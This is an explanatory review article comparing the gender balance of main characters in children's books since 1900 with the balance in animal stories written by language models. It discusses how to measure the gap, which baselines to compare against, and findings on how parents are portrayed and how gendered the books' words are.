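# Male and female characters in children's books and in stories written by language models

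## What is counted, and what reproducing or amplifying a gap means

Children's books have more male than female main characters, and researchers have counted them for more than fifty years. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learned to write from human text, and parents now use them to make stories for their children. When a model invents the characters, does it reproduce the imbalance in human stories, amplify it, or change it in some other way?

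The question has become practical because ordering a story now takes almost no effort. Google added Gemini Storybook to its Gemini app in August 2025. The user describes a story and gets a ten-page illustrated book with narration, in any of more than 45 languages, according to *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app* (Yawili, 2025). The book is ready in a few seconds, according to *Google Launches Personalized Gemini Storybook App to Industry Concern* (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Children can use Amazon's voice assistant themselves, offering ideas for plots, characters and themes and hearing a new story, according to Amazon's *About Stories with Alexa*.

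It is hard to say how many families do this. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, surveyed 1,578 parents of children aged eight and under. The parents reported that 24 percent of children use AI for "creative content" such as short stories or art, according to Axios' *Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users* (2025), but it is unclear whether that means 24 percent of all the children or only of those who use AI. In an American YouGov poll, 27 percent of fathers and 19 percent of mothers said they were likely to try an AI tool for bedtime stories, which is willingness rather than use. The Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users for all purposes, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), so it would produce a lot of stories even if only a small fraction of users asked for them.

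Some requests settle the characters' gender. One mother told Publishers Weekly that she had asked for a story about twins starting school with their big sister, to read to her own twin daughters, and got a book about squirrel sisters. Other requests leave it open. A sample request in Yawili's announcement asks for a story that teaches a seven-year-old boy to be kind to his little brother, with an elephant as the main character because the boy loves elephants. The request doesn't give the elephant's gender, so the model has to choose one or avoid specifying it. Laura Holmes, a former Google product manager who founded her own storytelling app, complained about a different default in Storybook. She reported that it drew fair-skinned children unless the user asked for something else.

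### Frequency, portrayal and the coder's decision

Studies of gender in stories measure frequency, which is the number of male and female characters, or portrayal, which is what those characters do and how the story describes them. A set of books can be balanced on one measure but not the other. For example, half the heroes might be girls, but all of those girls might stay at home. Casey, Novick and Lourenco (2021) write in *Sixty years of gender representation in children’s books* that unequal numbers might matter less if the content made up for them, though the studies of content they cite mostly found stereotypes.

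Studies of frequency usually count central characters, meaning the one a story is mainly about, as identified from its title, description or plot. Casey and colleagues kept only the 3,280 books with a single central character and excluded 2,801 that had several.

Measuring how characters are portrayed takes more work than counting them. In *Gender Roles in Chinese Children's Picture Books*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted protagonists and cover characters in 148 picture books from Chinese reading and award lists, and separately recorded clothing, activities, family and work roles, and behavior. In *What Might Books Be Teaching Young Children About Gender?*, Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2021) collected adults' judgments of how gendered individual words in 247 children's books are, and calculated which words tend to occur together.

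A coder first has to decide whether each character is male or female. Casey and colleagues looked for gendered nouns ("boy", "girl") and pronouns. If the text had neither, they used the character's name, provided that people commonly recognize it as masculine or feminine. *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), The Pudding's study of animals in about 300 popular picture books, used pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.", and family words such as "brother" and "mother", but not names. A bear called George, with no other gendered words in the text, would be male under Casey's rule and have no gender under The Pudding's.

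Neither team judged a character's gender from pictures. The Pudding cites Sandra Boynton's *But Not the Hippopotamus*, in which a bear and a hare wear bow ties but the text never genders them. A coder who marked them as boys would be assuming that bow ties are for boys, and such assumptions are part of what such a study is trying to measure. Zhou and colleagues did code pictures along with text, which is hard to avoid when studying clothing. But they left out books with animal protagonists, where the problem is worst, and recorded only what a picture or sentence explicitly shows.

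Two coders can still disagree, so Casey and colleagues had a second person re-code 30 percent of the books without seeing the first person's answers. Agreement was above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sets of machine-written stories are usually too large to code by hand, so software does the first pass. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) collected 23,800 short animal stories from six models and used a program that links each pronoun to the character or thing it stands for, so that an "it" referring to a jar of honey is not counted as referring to the bear. In the 200 stories they checked by hand, the program missed no female characters, but about a fifth of the stories it marked as feminine were not, so if anything it overcounts females.

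Casey and colleagues dropped characters with no stated gender. This excluded only 161 books, about 2.5 percent of the titles they had found, because they could not class the central character as male or female. The Pudding likewise found "it" used for only about 2 percent of the animals in its books. Language models, however, often leave animals without a gender, so the same rule would discard a large part of the data from their stories. Finkley and colleagues kept these characters and split them by whether the story used a neutral pronoun ("it", "they") or only repeated the noun ("the pig"). They also reported the two groups combined, because a reader learns about equally little about the pig's gender from "it gazed at the water" and "the pig gazed at the water". In what follows, both count as neutral.

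### How a language model comes to write a story

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). It learns these probabilities by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. If bears in that writing are mostly "he", then "he" becomes a likely word after a sentence about a bear. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This shapes how it responds to requests and can also change the probabilities, for instance by making "he" less likely and "it" more likely. The user's request, called the prompt, changes them again, because the model continues from it. The software then draws one word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the story is finished.

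A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. In an invented example, a model gives "he" a probability of 60 percent, "it" 30 percent and "she" 10 percent. At temperature 1 it writes the words at those rates, six "he" for every "she". At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. At 0.5 that means squaring them, which gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent, or 36 "he" for every "she". So in principle a low temperature could turn a moderate lean toward "he" into a near-total one with no change in what the model has learned. In practice temperature seems to matter little, at least for animal stories. Finkley and colleagues tried settings between 0.5 and 1.25 and saw no large differences.

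Because of the random draw, the same request can produce a male bear one time and a neutral one the next, so one story is very little evidence about a model. Finkley and colleagues therefore sent each model every combination of animal, setting and temperature 50 times and measured how often each outcome came up.

### Three measures and an invented example

Let M be the number of male characters in a set of stories, F the number of female characters and N the number of neutral ones. Three measures come out of these counts:

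- the male-to-female ratio, M/F
- the feminine share of all characters, F/(M+F+N)
- the feminine share of gendered characters, F/(M+F)

The male-to-female ratio and the female share of gendered characters give the same information. A ratio of 2 to 1 is a share of 33 percent, and 3 to 1 is 25 percent. The share is easier to use when females are rare. With 300 males and 3 females, the ratio is 100 to 1, and adding one female lowers it to 75 to 1, while the share rises only from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. With no females, the ratio is undefined.

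The feminine share of all characters also depends on N, so it falls when neutral characters become more common, even if they replace males and females in equal proportion.

Whether a model copies or enlarges an imbalance depends on what one compares it with. Call the human-made stories in the comparison the baseline, and suppose they have more males than females, so that their ratio is above 1. Then:

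- **Reproduction** means that the model's ratio is about the same as the baseline's, allowing for the variation one would expect by chance.
- **Amplification** means that the model's ratio is larger than the baseline's.
- **Reversal** means that the model's ratio is below 1, so that females outnumber males.

A ratio below the baseline's but still above 1 is a reduction. Defining all of these terms by the feminine share of gendered characters instead gives the same results. The comparison must use the same measure for the model and the baseline throughout.

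In this example with made-up numbers, the choice of measure decides the answer. Suppose 100 people and a model each write 100 stories about an animal, with one main character per story.

| | Male | Female | Neutral | M/F | F/(M+F+N) | F/(M+F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 15 | 40 | 3 | 15% | 25% |
| Model | 40 | 4 | 56 | 10 | 4% | 9% |

The model amplified the gap, because the ratio of males to females among gendered characters was 3 in the people's writing and 10 in the model's. Compared with the people, the model wrote 16 more neutral characters, 11 fewer females and 5 fewer males. The "Male" column alone would make the model look slightly less biased, because it shows the drop in males but not the larger drop in females.

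Suppose the 16 had come from both groups in proportion, 12 from the males and 4 from the females. The model would have written 33 males and 11 females. The ratio would still be 3, so the model would have reproduced the gap, but the feminine share of all characters would have dropped from 15 to 11 percent. Of the 11 points that the share loses in the table, 4 therefore come from the growth in neutral characters alone and 7 from a higher ratio of males to females among the rest. Readers cannot separate these effects if a study reports only one of the two shares.

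A child who heard all 100 of the model's stories would meet slightly fewer male heroes than in the human-written ones, and would meet a heroine once in 25 stories instead of about once in seven.

### Choosing the baseline

Published books are the obvious baseline, since a parent who reads a model's story aloud would probably have read a book otherwise. But studies sample published books differently. Casey and colleagues drew on award lists, retailers' best sellers, recommendations and publishers' catalogs, and they say their sample reflects what gets published and not directly what gets read. The Pudding took the picture books with the most ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. That sample is closer to what families have at home.

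With either kind of sample, some of the difference between picture books and a model's stories could also come from the difference in task. A picture book's author has thought about the characters and may have tried to avoid a stereotype, whereas the model is finishing a story in three sentences.

Giving people and models the same prompt mostly removes that problem. The Pudding's team asked more than 1,300 people to continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go to the river, and Finkley and colleagues later gave six models almost the same line. This baseline shows how a model differs from people on one task. The match was imperfect because the people also read a cover story about a 1980s study, meant to keep their minds off gender. They saw only the river version, so Finkley and colleagues compared their answers with the models' 5,950 river stories and left out those set on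 a farm or in a kitchen or store. The respondents were readers of The Pudding who answered a call on social media or by email, with a chance to win merchandise. They don't represent the general public, and children don't hear lines written quickly for a survey.

Whether a model amplifies the gap can depend on which of these two baselines it is compared with. Male animals were about twice as common as female ones in The Pudding's books, while male pronouns were nearly three times as common as female ones in the survey answers. A model with a male-to-female ratio of 2.5 would therefore amplify the imbalance in the books but reduce the one in the survey answers.

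The third possible baseline is the text the model learned from. Unlike the other two, it helps show whether the model changed the imbalance in that text. A model that writes ten male bears for every female one has amplified the survey respondents' imbalance, but the ratio in its training text may also have been ten to one. In that case, training reproduced the text's imbalance, and the increase over the survey comes from the choice of text.

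Most developers do not release their training text. Companies own most of the models, so researchers "can only poke at them from the outside," said Melanie Walsh, who worked on both The Pudding's study and *Neutrality Bites* (University of Washington, 2026). Of the six models in the later study, Olmo 3 is the best candidate for a direct count because the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington develop it in the open and publish its training data.

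Even then, someone would have to decide which part of the text to compare the stories with: children's stories only, all fiction, or every sentence on the web that mentions a bear. If the stories did not match the text, the cause could be the initial training or the post-training that followed, and separating the two would require comparing the same model before and after post-training. Finkley and colleagues suspect that post-training plays a part, because even models from the same company treated gender differently, but they could not rule out differences in the training text or in how the models are built.

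## Male and female main characters in children's books since 1900

The Caldecott Medal goes each year to the illustrator of an American picture book, and the judges also name a few honor books. *Sex-Role Socialization in Picture Books for Preschool Children*, published in 1972 by Weitzman, Eifler, Hokada and Ross, found that women and girls appeared much less often than men and boys in the titles, central roles and illustrations of prize-winning picture books. One of its samples was the 18 Caldecott winners and honor books of 1967 to 1971. The pictures in those books showed 261 males and 23 females, a ratio of about 11 to 1, according to *The appearance of gender in award winning childrens books*.

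Later studies found much smaller ratios among central characters, partly because counting pictures measures something different. A book about one boy in a fishing village has one male hero, but its pictures could show dozens of men. With only 18 books, a few crowded ones can also dominate the total. But Weitzman and her colleagues also examined winners of the Newbery Medal, which rewards writing, as well as etiquette books and the cheap picture books of the Little Golden Books series. The differences ran in the same direction in all of them, according to Hale's *How Far…or Not…Have We Come?*.

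The study was easy to repeat because the Caldecott list is short and public and grows every year. *Sex Role Socialization in Picture Books* (Williams, Vernon and colleagues, 1987) updated it and found the numbers of male and female characters closer to equal, though the characters still behaved in traditional ways. According to Hale, Gooden and Gooden (2001) found equal numbers of male and female main characters but still more males in the illustrations. *A 21st Century Update of Gender Portrayal in Caldecott Winners* (2016) repeated the older Caldecott studies and concluded that representation was becoming more equal.

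Small samples can produce very different results, however. In 2006, Mykol Hamilton and three colleagues published a study of 200 picture books, including the 30 Caldecott winners and honor books of 1995 to 2001 and 155 books from the bestseller lists of 1999 to 2001. The Caldecott books had 2.6 males for every female and the bestsellers had 1.5, according to *Picture Books and Gender* (2007), a post about the study on the blog Oz and Ends. Another team found parity in books from about the same period, the late 1990s.

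Hamilton's team considered the difference between prize winners and bestsellers only borderline significant. If each of the 30 Caldecott books had one main character, a male-to-female ratio of 2.6 would mean about 22 males and 8 females, and a ratio of 1.5 would mean 18 and 12, a difference of only four books.

### A century of American books

Liz Grauerholz and Bernice Pescosolido published the first long time series in 1989, covering children's books from 1900 to 1984. Both later joined a larger project led by the sociologist Janice McCabe. *Gender in Twentieth-Century Children's Books* (McCabe, Fairchild and colleagues, 2011) examined the titles and central characters of 5,618 books published in the United States over the whole century.

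Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* lists three sources for the books: the Caldecott books from 1938 to 2000, the Little Golden Books from 1942 to 1993 and the Children's Catalog from 1900 to 2000. Prize judges selected the Caldecott books. The Catalog is a reference work that many librarians once used to build their collections, while Little Golden Books sold mostly in grocery and drug stores, according to Ms. Magazine.

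Males appeared in titles nearly twice as often as females and were central characters 1.6 times as often. Counting only males and females, 38 percent of central characters were female. McCabe and colleagues found that females did not outnumber males on any measure in any of the three sources.

Florida State University's summary implies a somewhat larger gap, about 1.8 to 1. In an average year, 57 percent of the books had male central characters and 31 percent had female ones. The difference probably comes from averaging by year, which would give a year with five books as much weight as a year with a hundred. Some years seem to have had few books, because adult men or male animals were central in up to 100 percent of a year's books, which is unlikely in a large sample. The ratio of 1.6 to 1 is the better estimate for the set as a whole.

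The gap was smallest between boys and girls and largest between male and female animals. Male animals were central characters in more than 23 percent of books in an average year and female animals in 7.5 percent, or about 3 to 1. By the 1990s, male and female human characters were nearly equal in number, but male animals still outnumbered female ones by nearly 2 to 1. According to Florida State University, one of the researchers' theories was that publishers used animals to avoid the question of gender but failed, because most of the animals still had a gender, usually male.

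A common objection to the early studies is that prize lists don't represent what children read. McCabe's comparison partly answers it, because the cheap Little Golden Books had the widest gap of the three sources. A researcher who looked only at Caldecott books would have underestimated the imbalance in the books sold at the grocery store. But in Hamilton's sample, the prize winners were more skewed toward male characters than the bestsellers were. Prize lists can evidently understate or overstate the imbalance, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for them.

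### The dip in the middle of the century

The gap between male and female main characters was wider from the 1930s to the 1960s than in the first three decades of the 20th century, and it narrowed afterward. Most measures improved significantly between 1970 and 2000, according to New College of Florida's *New College Professor Emily Fairchild Co-Authors Study on Gender Bias* (2011).

McCabe and her colleagues explain this by the history of feminism. American women campaigned for the vote in the early twentieth century, winning it nationally in 1920, and a new women's movement began in the 1960s. The most male-dominated books come from the decades in between. According to Live Science, the researchers argue that activism makes female characters more common and backlash against feminism makes them rarer. Daniel Tope, one of the researchers, told Florida State University that greater parity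 among central characters "became more normative" after the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s.

Unlike a story of gradual progress, the explanation accounts for why books from the 1950s could have a larger share of male main characters than books from the 1910s. But the evidence for it is thin, because the gap widened only once and narrowed only once over the century. Anything else that was different in the middle of the century, such as the postwar ideal of the housewife or the growth of mass-market publishing, fits that pattern about equally well.

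The mix of books in the data also changed. Little Golden Books, the most unequal of the three sources, enter the data only in 1942. Adding them would have raised the overall ratio in the 1940s even if no publisher had changed its habits. This can't fully explain the wide gap, which began in the 1930s and narrowed after 1970 while the series was still in the data. The Children's Catalog covers the entire century, so a trend within the Catalog alone isn't affected by the addition of Little Golden Books.

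In a 2003 study that Hale describes, Clark and colleagues found a long-term rise in the visibility of female characters in Caldecott books from the 1930s to the 1960s. This is compatible with McCabe's result if female characters started from a very low level. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that books improve when activism is strong, because the rise took place in decades with less activism.

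Emily Fairchild, another of McCabe's co-authors, told New College of Florida that representations change as women's position in society changes, and that they are more equal when there is more activism. These are separate claims, because women's jobs, education and legal rights could affect books without any campaign, for example by changing who writes and buys them. The American data show that the imbalance can grow as well as shrink. They are consistent with an effect of activism but can't establish it. A better test would use countries whose women's movements peaked at other times. If activism affects the imbalance, it should grow and shrink at different times there too.

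McCabe and her colleagues call the overall disparity "symbolic annihilation", media researchers' term for leaving a group out of stories, or nearly so, in a way that suggests the group matters less in society. The term is strong for a ratio of 1.6 to 1, which still leaves thousands of heroines, but it fits the animal characters better. According to Florida State University, only one Caldecott winner had a female animal as a central character and no male central character: *Have You Seen My Duckling?*, about a mother duck looking for her duckling. Using the term also implies that the disparity affects readers, which a count of characters cannot show.

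### From 1960 to 2020

McCabe's data end in 2000, with a ratio of about 1.2 to 1 for the final decade. Casey and colleagues extended the record by twenty years. In the summer of 2019 they searched 67 sources and found 6,580 titles. They kept books that were for sale in the United States, published between 1960 and 2020, and meant for readers from birth to 16. Each book also needed a single central character and either one author of identifiable gender or several authors of the same gender. Of the 3,280 books that met these criteria, 2,638 were published in 2000 or later.

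To measure change over time they used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome depend on other factors. Here the outcome is whether the central character is male. The odds of that are the number of male characters divided by the number of female ones, which is just the male-to-female ratio. The model is

ln(M/F) = a + b × year

where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are numbers estimated from the books. Each additional year multiplies the ratio by e^b, so a negative b means that the ratio is falling.

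For the full period, Casey and colleagues report a b of −0.02 and a yearly multiplier of 0.99 for the ratio of masculine to feminine main characters. Both figures are rounded, and both are consistent with a fall of about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, a ratio of 3 to 1 would fall to 1.2 to 1 in sixty years. Between 2000 and 2020 the ratio fell by about 2 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4 percent. It was 1.22 to 1 for the last decade and 1.12 to 1 for the last five years, which correspond to feminine shares of 45 and 47 percent.

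If authors chose the gender of their main characters by tossing a coin, a sample would need about 1,200 books before a ratio of 1.12 to 1 fell outside the usual range of chance, and about 400 books for a ratio of 1.22 to 1. The whole sample has 2,638 books for the two decades since 2000, and the search took place before the final year began. The ratio of 1.22 for the last decade is therefore good evidence that males were still ahead, but the true ratio for the last five years, measured at 1.12, could be close to parity.

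The older part of the sample has a different weakness. It contains only 642 books from the forty years before 2000, all of which were still for sale in 2019. A picture book from 1965 that is still sold is usually a classic, which may differ from other books of that year. If the books still for sale have more male heroes than those no longer sold, the long-term decline looks steeper than it was. McCabe's sources don't have this problem, because they list books whether or not they are still sold.

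The two studies also give different ratios of male to female main characters for the 1990s. Extending Casey's trend back from the 2010s at 2 percent a year gives a ratio of about 1.8 for the mid-1990s, and even the slowest rate in the confidence interval gives about 1.5. McCabe and her colleagues found about 1.2 for that decade. The samples differ in the ages they cover, in how they treat books with several main characters, and in which old books they include. Both studies find that the gap narrowed in recent decades, but these differences mean that McCabe's 1.2 for the 1990s and Casey's 1.22 for the 2010s are not evidence that the ratio stayed the same, and the two studies should not be combined into one long trend.

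### Who writes the book, and what kind of hero it has

The male-to-female ratio varies widely between kinds of books. Casey and colleagues ran a second regression with four factors. With the other factors held constant, the ratio was 3.57 times as high in books by men as in books by women, 2.6 times as high for non-human central characters as for human ones, and 1.33 times as high in non-fiction as in fiction. The fourth factor was the age of the intended reader, in six groups from infants to teenagers, and the ratio fell by 12% with each step up in age.

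Some of these factors depend on each other, so the averages can mislead. The table gives the number of male central characters for each female one in Casey and colleagues' sample. "Non-human" includes toys, vehicles and plants as well as animals.

| | Human characters | Non-human characters |
|---|---|---|
| Books by men | 2.95 | 4.19 |
| Books by women | 0.75 | 2.27 |
| Fiction | 0.95 | 3.09 |
| Non-fiction | 1.73 | 1.00 |

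Women wrote about four girls for every three boys when the main character was human, but more than twice as many males as females when the main character was an animal or an object. Men wrote more males in both cases. In fiction, human characters were split about evenly between the sexes (the ratio of 0.95 is within the range of chance), while about three-quarters of non-human characters were male.

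The table helps settle an older disagreement about whether an author's gender affects the gender of the characters. Hamilton's team found that women wrote about equal numbers of male and female characters, while men wrote more males. Several other studies found no effect of the author's gender, but they included books from before 1995, when there may have been fewer female authors. Casey's much larger sample supports Hamilton's finding that men and women differ. It also suggests that women's books can have equal numbers overall because they favor girls among human characters and males among nonhuman characters.

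In books by women, the ratio of male to female main characters fell by 22% with each step up in age group, so books for older children had relatively more heroines. Books by men showed no significant change with age. Casey and colleagues suggest that women may think older children are better able to understand gender inequality and so benefit more from reading about girls. They did not ask any authors, however, and the choices of publishers or buyers could also explain the pattern.

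The growing share of books written by women can explain at most part of the narrowing since 1960. It would lower the overall ratio of male to female main characters even if men and women had each kept writing about the same mix. But men's books for younger children became less male-dominated over the sixty years, and so did women's books for older children.

The more recent progress toward parity seems to have come largely from non-fiction about people. Over the full sixty years, male characters' lead over female characters shrank significantly in fiction, for humans and non-humans alike, but neither trend held in 2000 to 2020 alone. Non-fiction about humans showed no significant change over the sixty years but moved significantly toward parity in the last twenty. This is plausible, because human characters in fiction were already close to parity, whereas biographies started out with mostly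 men. The lack of a recent trend among non-human characters is weaker evidence, since there were only 697 of them in all. The Pudding's count of popular animal books also found no obvious improvement over the last 25 years, according to one of its makers in Books for Keeps.

Casey and colleagues think that authors and publishers are now aware of the imbalance and correct it where they easily can. A novelist can make the hero a girl without contradicting any facts, while a writer of history books has to describe a past in which men held most of the prominent positions. This explains the human column of the table. It doesn't explain why fictional animals are still so often male, since an author can easily write about a female bear. Habit seems a better explanation for animals, because an author who thinks carefully about whether a child should be a boy or a girl may not think about a bear's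 sex at all.

Stories by a language model with two male characters for every female would have a higher proportion of males than the fiction in Casey's sample if the characters are human, and a lower proportion if they are not.

These ratios don't account for sales or for the many books with several central characters. Casey and colleagues point out that girls may be more common in those books, for example because authors think of girls as more sociable.

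Counting the books with several heroes could narrow the gap between males and females. For every 100 books with a single hero, the search turned up about 85 with several. At the last decade's ratio of 1.22 males per female, the 100 single heroes would be 55 males and 45 females. If the other 85 books each had one boy and one girl as heroes, the totals would be 140 males and 130 females, and the ratio would drop to about 1.08. Adding equal numbers of boys and girls can't reverse the gap, so females would outnumber males only if the books with several heroes had more girls than boys.

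### Bestsellers and books from other countries

Sales figures get closer to what families have at home. *Must monsters always be male?* (Ferguson, 2018) reports on the 100 bestselling picture books of 2017 in Britain, which the Observer newspaper analyzed with the market research company Nielsen. Lead characters were 50 percent more likely to be male than female, and this ratio of 1.5 to 1 is the right one to compare with counts of central characters. The article opens by saying that males were twice as likely to take leading roles, and other outlets repeated this figure, but it applies to characters who had both a main role and a speaking part.

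Across all characters, major and minor, there were three males for every two females, and a fifth of the books had no female characters. Only 40 percent of the characters with a gender were human. The rest, such as animals, vegetables and crayons, were 73 percent more likely to be male than female. These figures imply about 1.2 males for every female among the human characters. Males therefore outnumber females by more among nonhuman characters than among humans in the bestsellers too, though the difference is smaller than in Casey's data, perhaps because the newspaper also counted minor characters.

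The bestsellers of 2017 had 1.5 male main characters for every female one, while Casey's figure for books published that decade was 1.22. The two figures cover different countries and readers of different ages. The age of the books probably matters as well, since only half of the 100 bestsellers had come out in the previous five years. Deirdre McDermott, who publishes picture books at Walker Books, told the Observer that parents return to books they know from their own childhood. If so, a more even balance in new books would take decades to reach the books that parents read to their children.

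Old favorites can't be the whole reason, because nearly 20 percent of the bestsellers from the previous five years had no female characters, about the same proportion as in the full list. The sales figures also don't prove that families avoid heroines. Some researchers have suggested that publishers prefer male heroes because they sell better, but Ferguson notes that the top seller of the year was Julia Donaldson's *The Detective Dog*, about a brave female dog with a male sidekick. One book is weak evidence against a general tendency, but it shows that a book with a female animal as its hero can be a bestseller.

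A list of the 100 bestselling New Zealand children's books of 2017 had a similar gender balance to the British list, according to The Sapling's *Gender (im)balance in NZ children's books*. Chinese picture books are a better test of whether the American pattern is universal, because a large share of them come from a different literary tradition. Zhou and colleagues compared picture books by Chinese authors with translations of foreign ones.

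Among the 79 books by Chinese authors, 40 had a male protagonist and 26 a female one, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Ten had one of each, and three had no protagonist with an identifiable gender. The 69 translated books had 40 male and 19 female protagonists, or 2.1 to 1. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that foreign authors favor males more than Chinese authors do. The imbalance in the Chinese group could be due to chance, since a split at least as uneven as 40 to 26 would occur about one time in ten if male and female protagonists were equally likely. A split at least as uneven as the combined 80 to 45 would occur well under one time in a hundred.

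The Chinese sample excludes books with animal protagonists, which made up at least a quarter of the titles on the original lists. It also excludes popular science. Nearly all its protagonists are human, and males still outnumber females by about 1.8 to 1. In Casey's American sample, male and female human characters in fiction were equally common. The finding that the gap is now mostly among animal characters may therefore not hold outside English-language books.

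Some of the difference could come from how the books were selected, though. Zhou and colleagues used a Ministry of Education list, prizes and a foundation's reading catalog, which reflect what adults recommend, and they did not separate older books from newer ones. The translated books are a particularly unusual sample of foreign literature because they had to appeal to Chinese publishers and then to the people who make the lists. But the direction of the difference agrees with earlier studies that Zhou and colleagues cite. A comparison of British and Chinese bestsellers found more males in both countries, and a study of textbooks from 34 countries found that female characters were generally underrepresented.

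Films offer a check on the evidence from books. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (2026) measured how long male and female characters were on screen in popular animated films from 1980 to 2025. Males had roughly three times as much screen time as females, though the gap narrowed from about 2010. Screen time also depends on how long each character stays in view, so the ratio isn't directly comparable with a count of heroes. But the split between human and non-human characters resembles the one in books. Female humans gained screen time, while non-human characters remained mostly male.

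## What male and female characters do and how they are described

In American fiction about people, heroines are now about as common as heroes, but what they do in the stories can still differ.

Diekman and Murnen (2004), in *Learning to Be Little Women and Little Men*, looked for inequality in books recommended as nonsexist by comparing them with books labeled sexist. The 20 books were all for middle-school readers. College students each filled in a 72-item questionnaire about one book, with questions such as whether only the males were dominant and whether the females were the males' natural servants. Their answers suggested that the books recommended as nonsexist also contained inequality. In particular, books praised for their portrayal of girls seldom put male characters in traditionally feminine roles.

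This may be because a girl who fights a dragon is easy to notice and recommend. A boy who looks after a baby breaks with tradition just as much, but someone who judges a book by its heroine may not notice that it has no such boy. Twenty books is a small sample, and readers can disagree about who is "dominant". But the students judged whole stories, which isn't possible in most of the larger studies below.

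### Mothers and fathers

Portrayals of parents can show whether men in children's books take on traditionally feminine roles. *Parental Role Portrayals in Twentieth Century Children's Picture Books* (DeWitt, Cready and Seward, 2013) used a random sample of 300 books from the 2001 edition of the Children's Catalog, the librarians' reference work that McCabe and her colleagues also used. The sample had 50 books from before 1960, 50 from each of the next four decades and 50 from 2000. Of the 300 books, 251 had a child character, and of those 251, 177 had a mother and 128 had a father. The researchers recorded whether each parent did any of 21 things, which they sorted into five roles.

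| Role | Books with a mother in which she does it | Books with a father in which he does it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurturing (affection, comfort, praise, teaching) | 51% | 42% |
| Practical care (feeding, washing, dressing) | 36% | 11% |
| Companionship (play, outings) | 25% | 32% |
| Discipline | 14% | 11% |
| Work outside the home | 6% | 27% |

Mothers and fathers differed most in practical care and paid work. Only ten mothers worked outside the home, including an Easter Bunny and an artist who painted Easter eggs. Comforting a child was about equally common for both parents, at 11 and 12 percent.

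The table probably understates the difference in nurturing, for two reasons. A father who hugs his child once counts as much as a mother who comforts hers on every page. The percentages also leave out books in which the parent never appears, and fathers were missing more often. Of all 251 books, 90 had a nurturing mother and 54 had a nurturing father.

DeWitt and colleagues expected the roles to become more equal over the century, but none of the trends they tested was statistically significant. They concluded that picture books have consistently shown a breadwinning father and a homemaking mother. The books include only ten working mothers across six periods, too few to reveal a trend in mothers' jobs. For fathers, the conclusion seems too strong. A nurturing father appeared in 7 percent of the books from before 1960 (3 of 45) and 37 percent of those from 2000 (14 of 38). Chance would rarely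 produce a gap that large between two periods chosen in advance. Picking the two most different periods after seeing the results overstates the evidence for a change, but it is still hard to read these numbers as evidence that nothing changed.

The early books are also an unusual sample, because they include only books that librarians recommended in 2001, and Beatrix Potter and Dr. Seuss wrote 15 of the 50. There is some evidence that portrayals in later books were stable. According to the University of Delaware, two researchers found that portrayals of fathers in award-winning children's books had changed little over two decades.

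### How gendered the words are

Hand coding limits researchers to behaviors they thought of in advance. Lewis and colleagues instead examined how masculine or feminine a book's words are, whatever those words describe. They used 247 books for children aged five and under, containing about 200,000 words in total. The books came from Amazon's best sellers, a survey of Canadians, *Time* magazine's list of the best children's books and an earlier research collection.

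The researchers had 339 adults rate 2,373 of these words from 1 (very masculine) to 5 (very feminine), with at least ten ratings per word. The raters considered "axe" and "engine" masculine, "cuddle" and "pink" feminine, and "nose" neutral. About 30 percent of the words leaned significantly feminine and 24 percent masculine.

A book's gender score is the average rating of all its rated words, counting a word each time it appears. Suppose a very short book has "axe" (rated 2) twice, "nose" (rated 3) five times and "cuddle" (rated 4) once. Its score is (2×2 + 5×3 + 1×4)/8, or about 2.9, which is slightly masculine. The real books averaged 2.98, very close to the midpoint. *Curious George* was near the masculine end, *Chrysanthemum* near the feminine end and *The Polar Express* in the middle.

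This score reflects the characters' gender as well as the book's content, because words such as "she", "mom" and "Amelia" also have ratings. A book about a girl who repairs engines would still get a feminine score. Lewis and colleagues therefore calculated one score from names, pronouns and family words and another from all other words, which they call content. The two scores were only moderately correlated (0.27), so one explains about 7 percent of the variation in the other. The content score averaged 3.07 in books with a female main character and 3.00 in books with a male one. This difference is small on a five-point scale, but most words in any book are neutral and pull both averages toward the middle.

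The researchers also grouped the rated words by meaning into 100 clusters. Of these, 21 leaned feminine, 19 leaned masculine and 60 leaned neither way. The feminine clusters included affection ("kisses", "tears"), communication ("listened", "explained"), school and food. The masculine clusters included tools, vehicles, professions ("judge", "sailor"), vigorous movement ("climbed", "tossed") and zoo animals.

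The clusters show that children's books contain many words that adults associate with one sex, but not which characters those words describe. Adult raters judged the gender of each word, and a program that had learned from Wikipedia which words are similar grouped them. "Axe" would therefore be in a masculine cluster even if a girl held every axe in all 247 books.

In one part of the study, 152 adults read complete books from a set of 45 and listed what each character did and was like. Male characters were more than twice as likely as female ones to be called "playful" or "fun", and female characters were more than twice as likely to be called "caring" or "quiet". The books' gender scores also predicted how masculine or feminine the readers' words were, so these simple averages seem to capture something about the stories. But readers knew each character's gender and may have called the same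 behavior "caring" in a girl and "friendly" in a boy. Giving half the readers a version with the genders swapped would show whether the differences come from the stories or from the readers.

In the second part, Lewis and colleagues replaced the adult ratings with a program that processed only the children's books. It gave each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar lists. They then measured how close each word was to "she", "girl", "sister" and other female words, and subtracted how close it was to "he", "boy", "brother" and other male words. These scores correlated with the adults' ratings at 0.27. They used the same method to test for four stereotypes and found three: women with family and men with careers, women with language and men with math, and women with art and men with math. All three were stronger than in a sample of adult fiction of the same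 size. They did not find the fourth, which associates women with good and men with bad.

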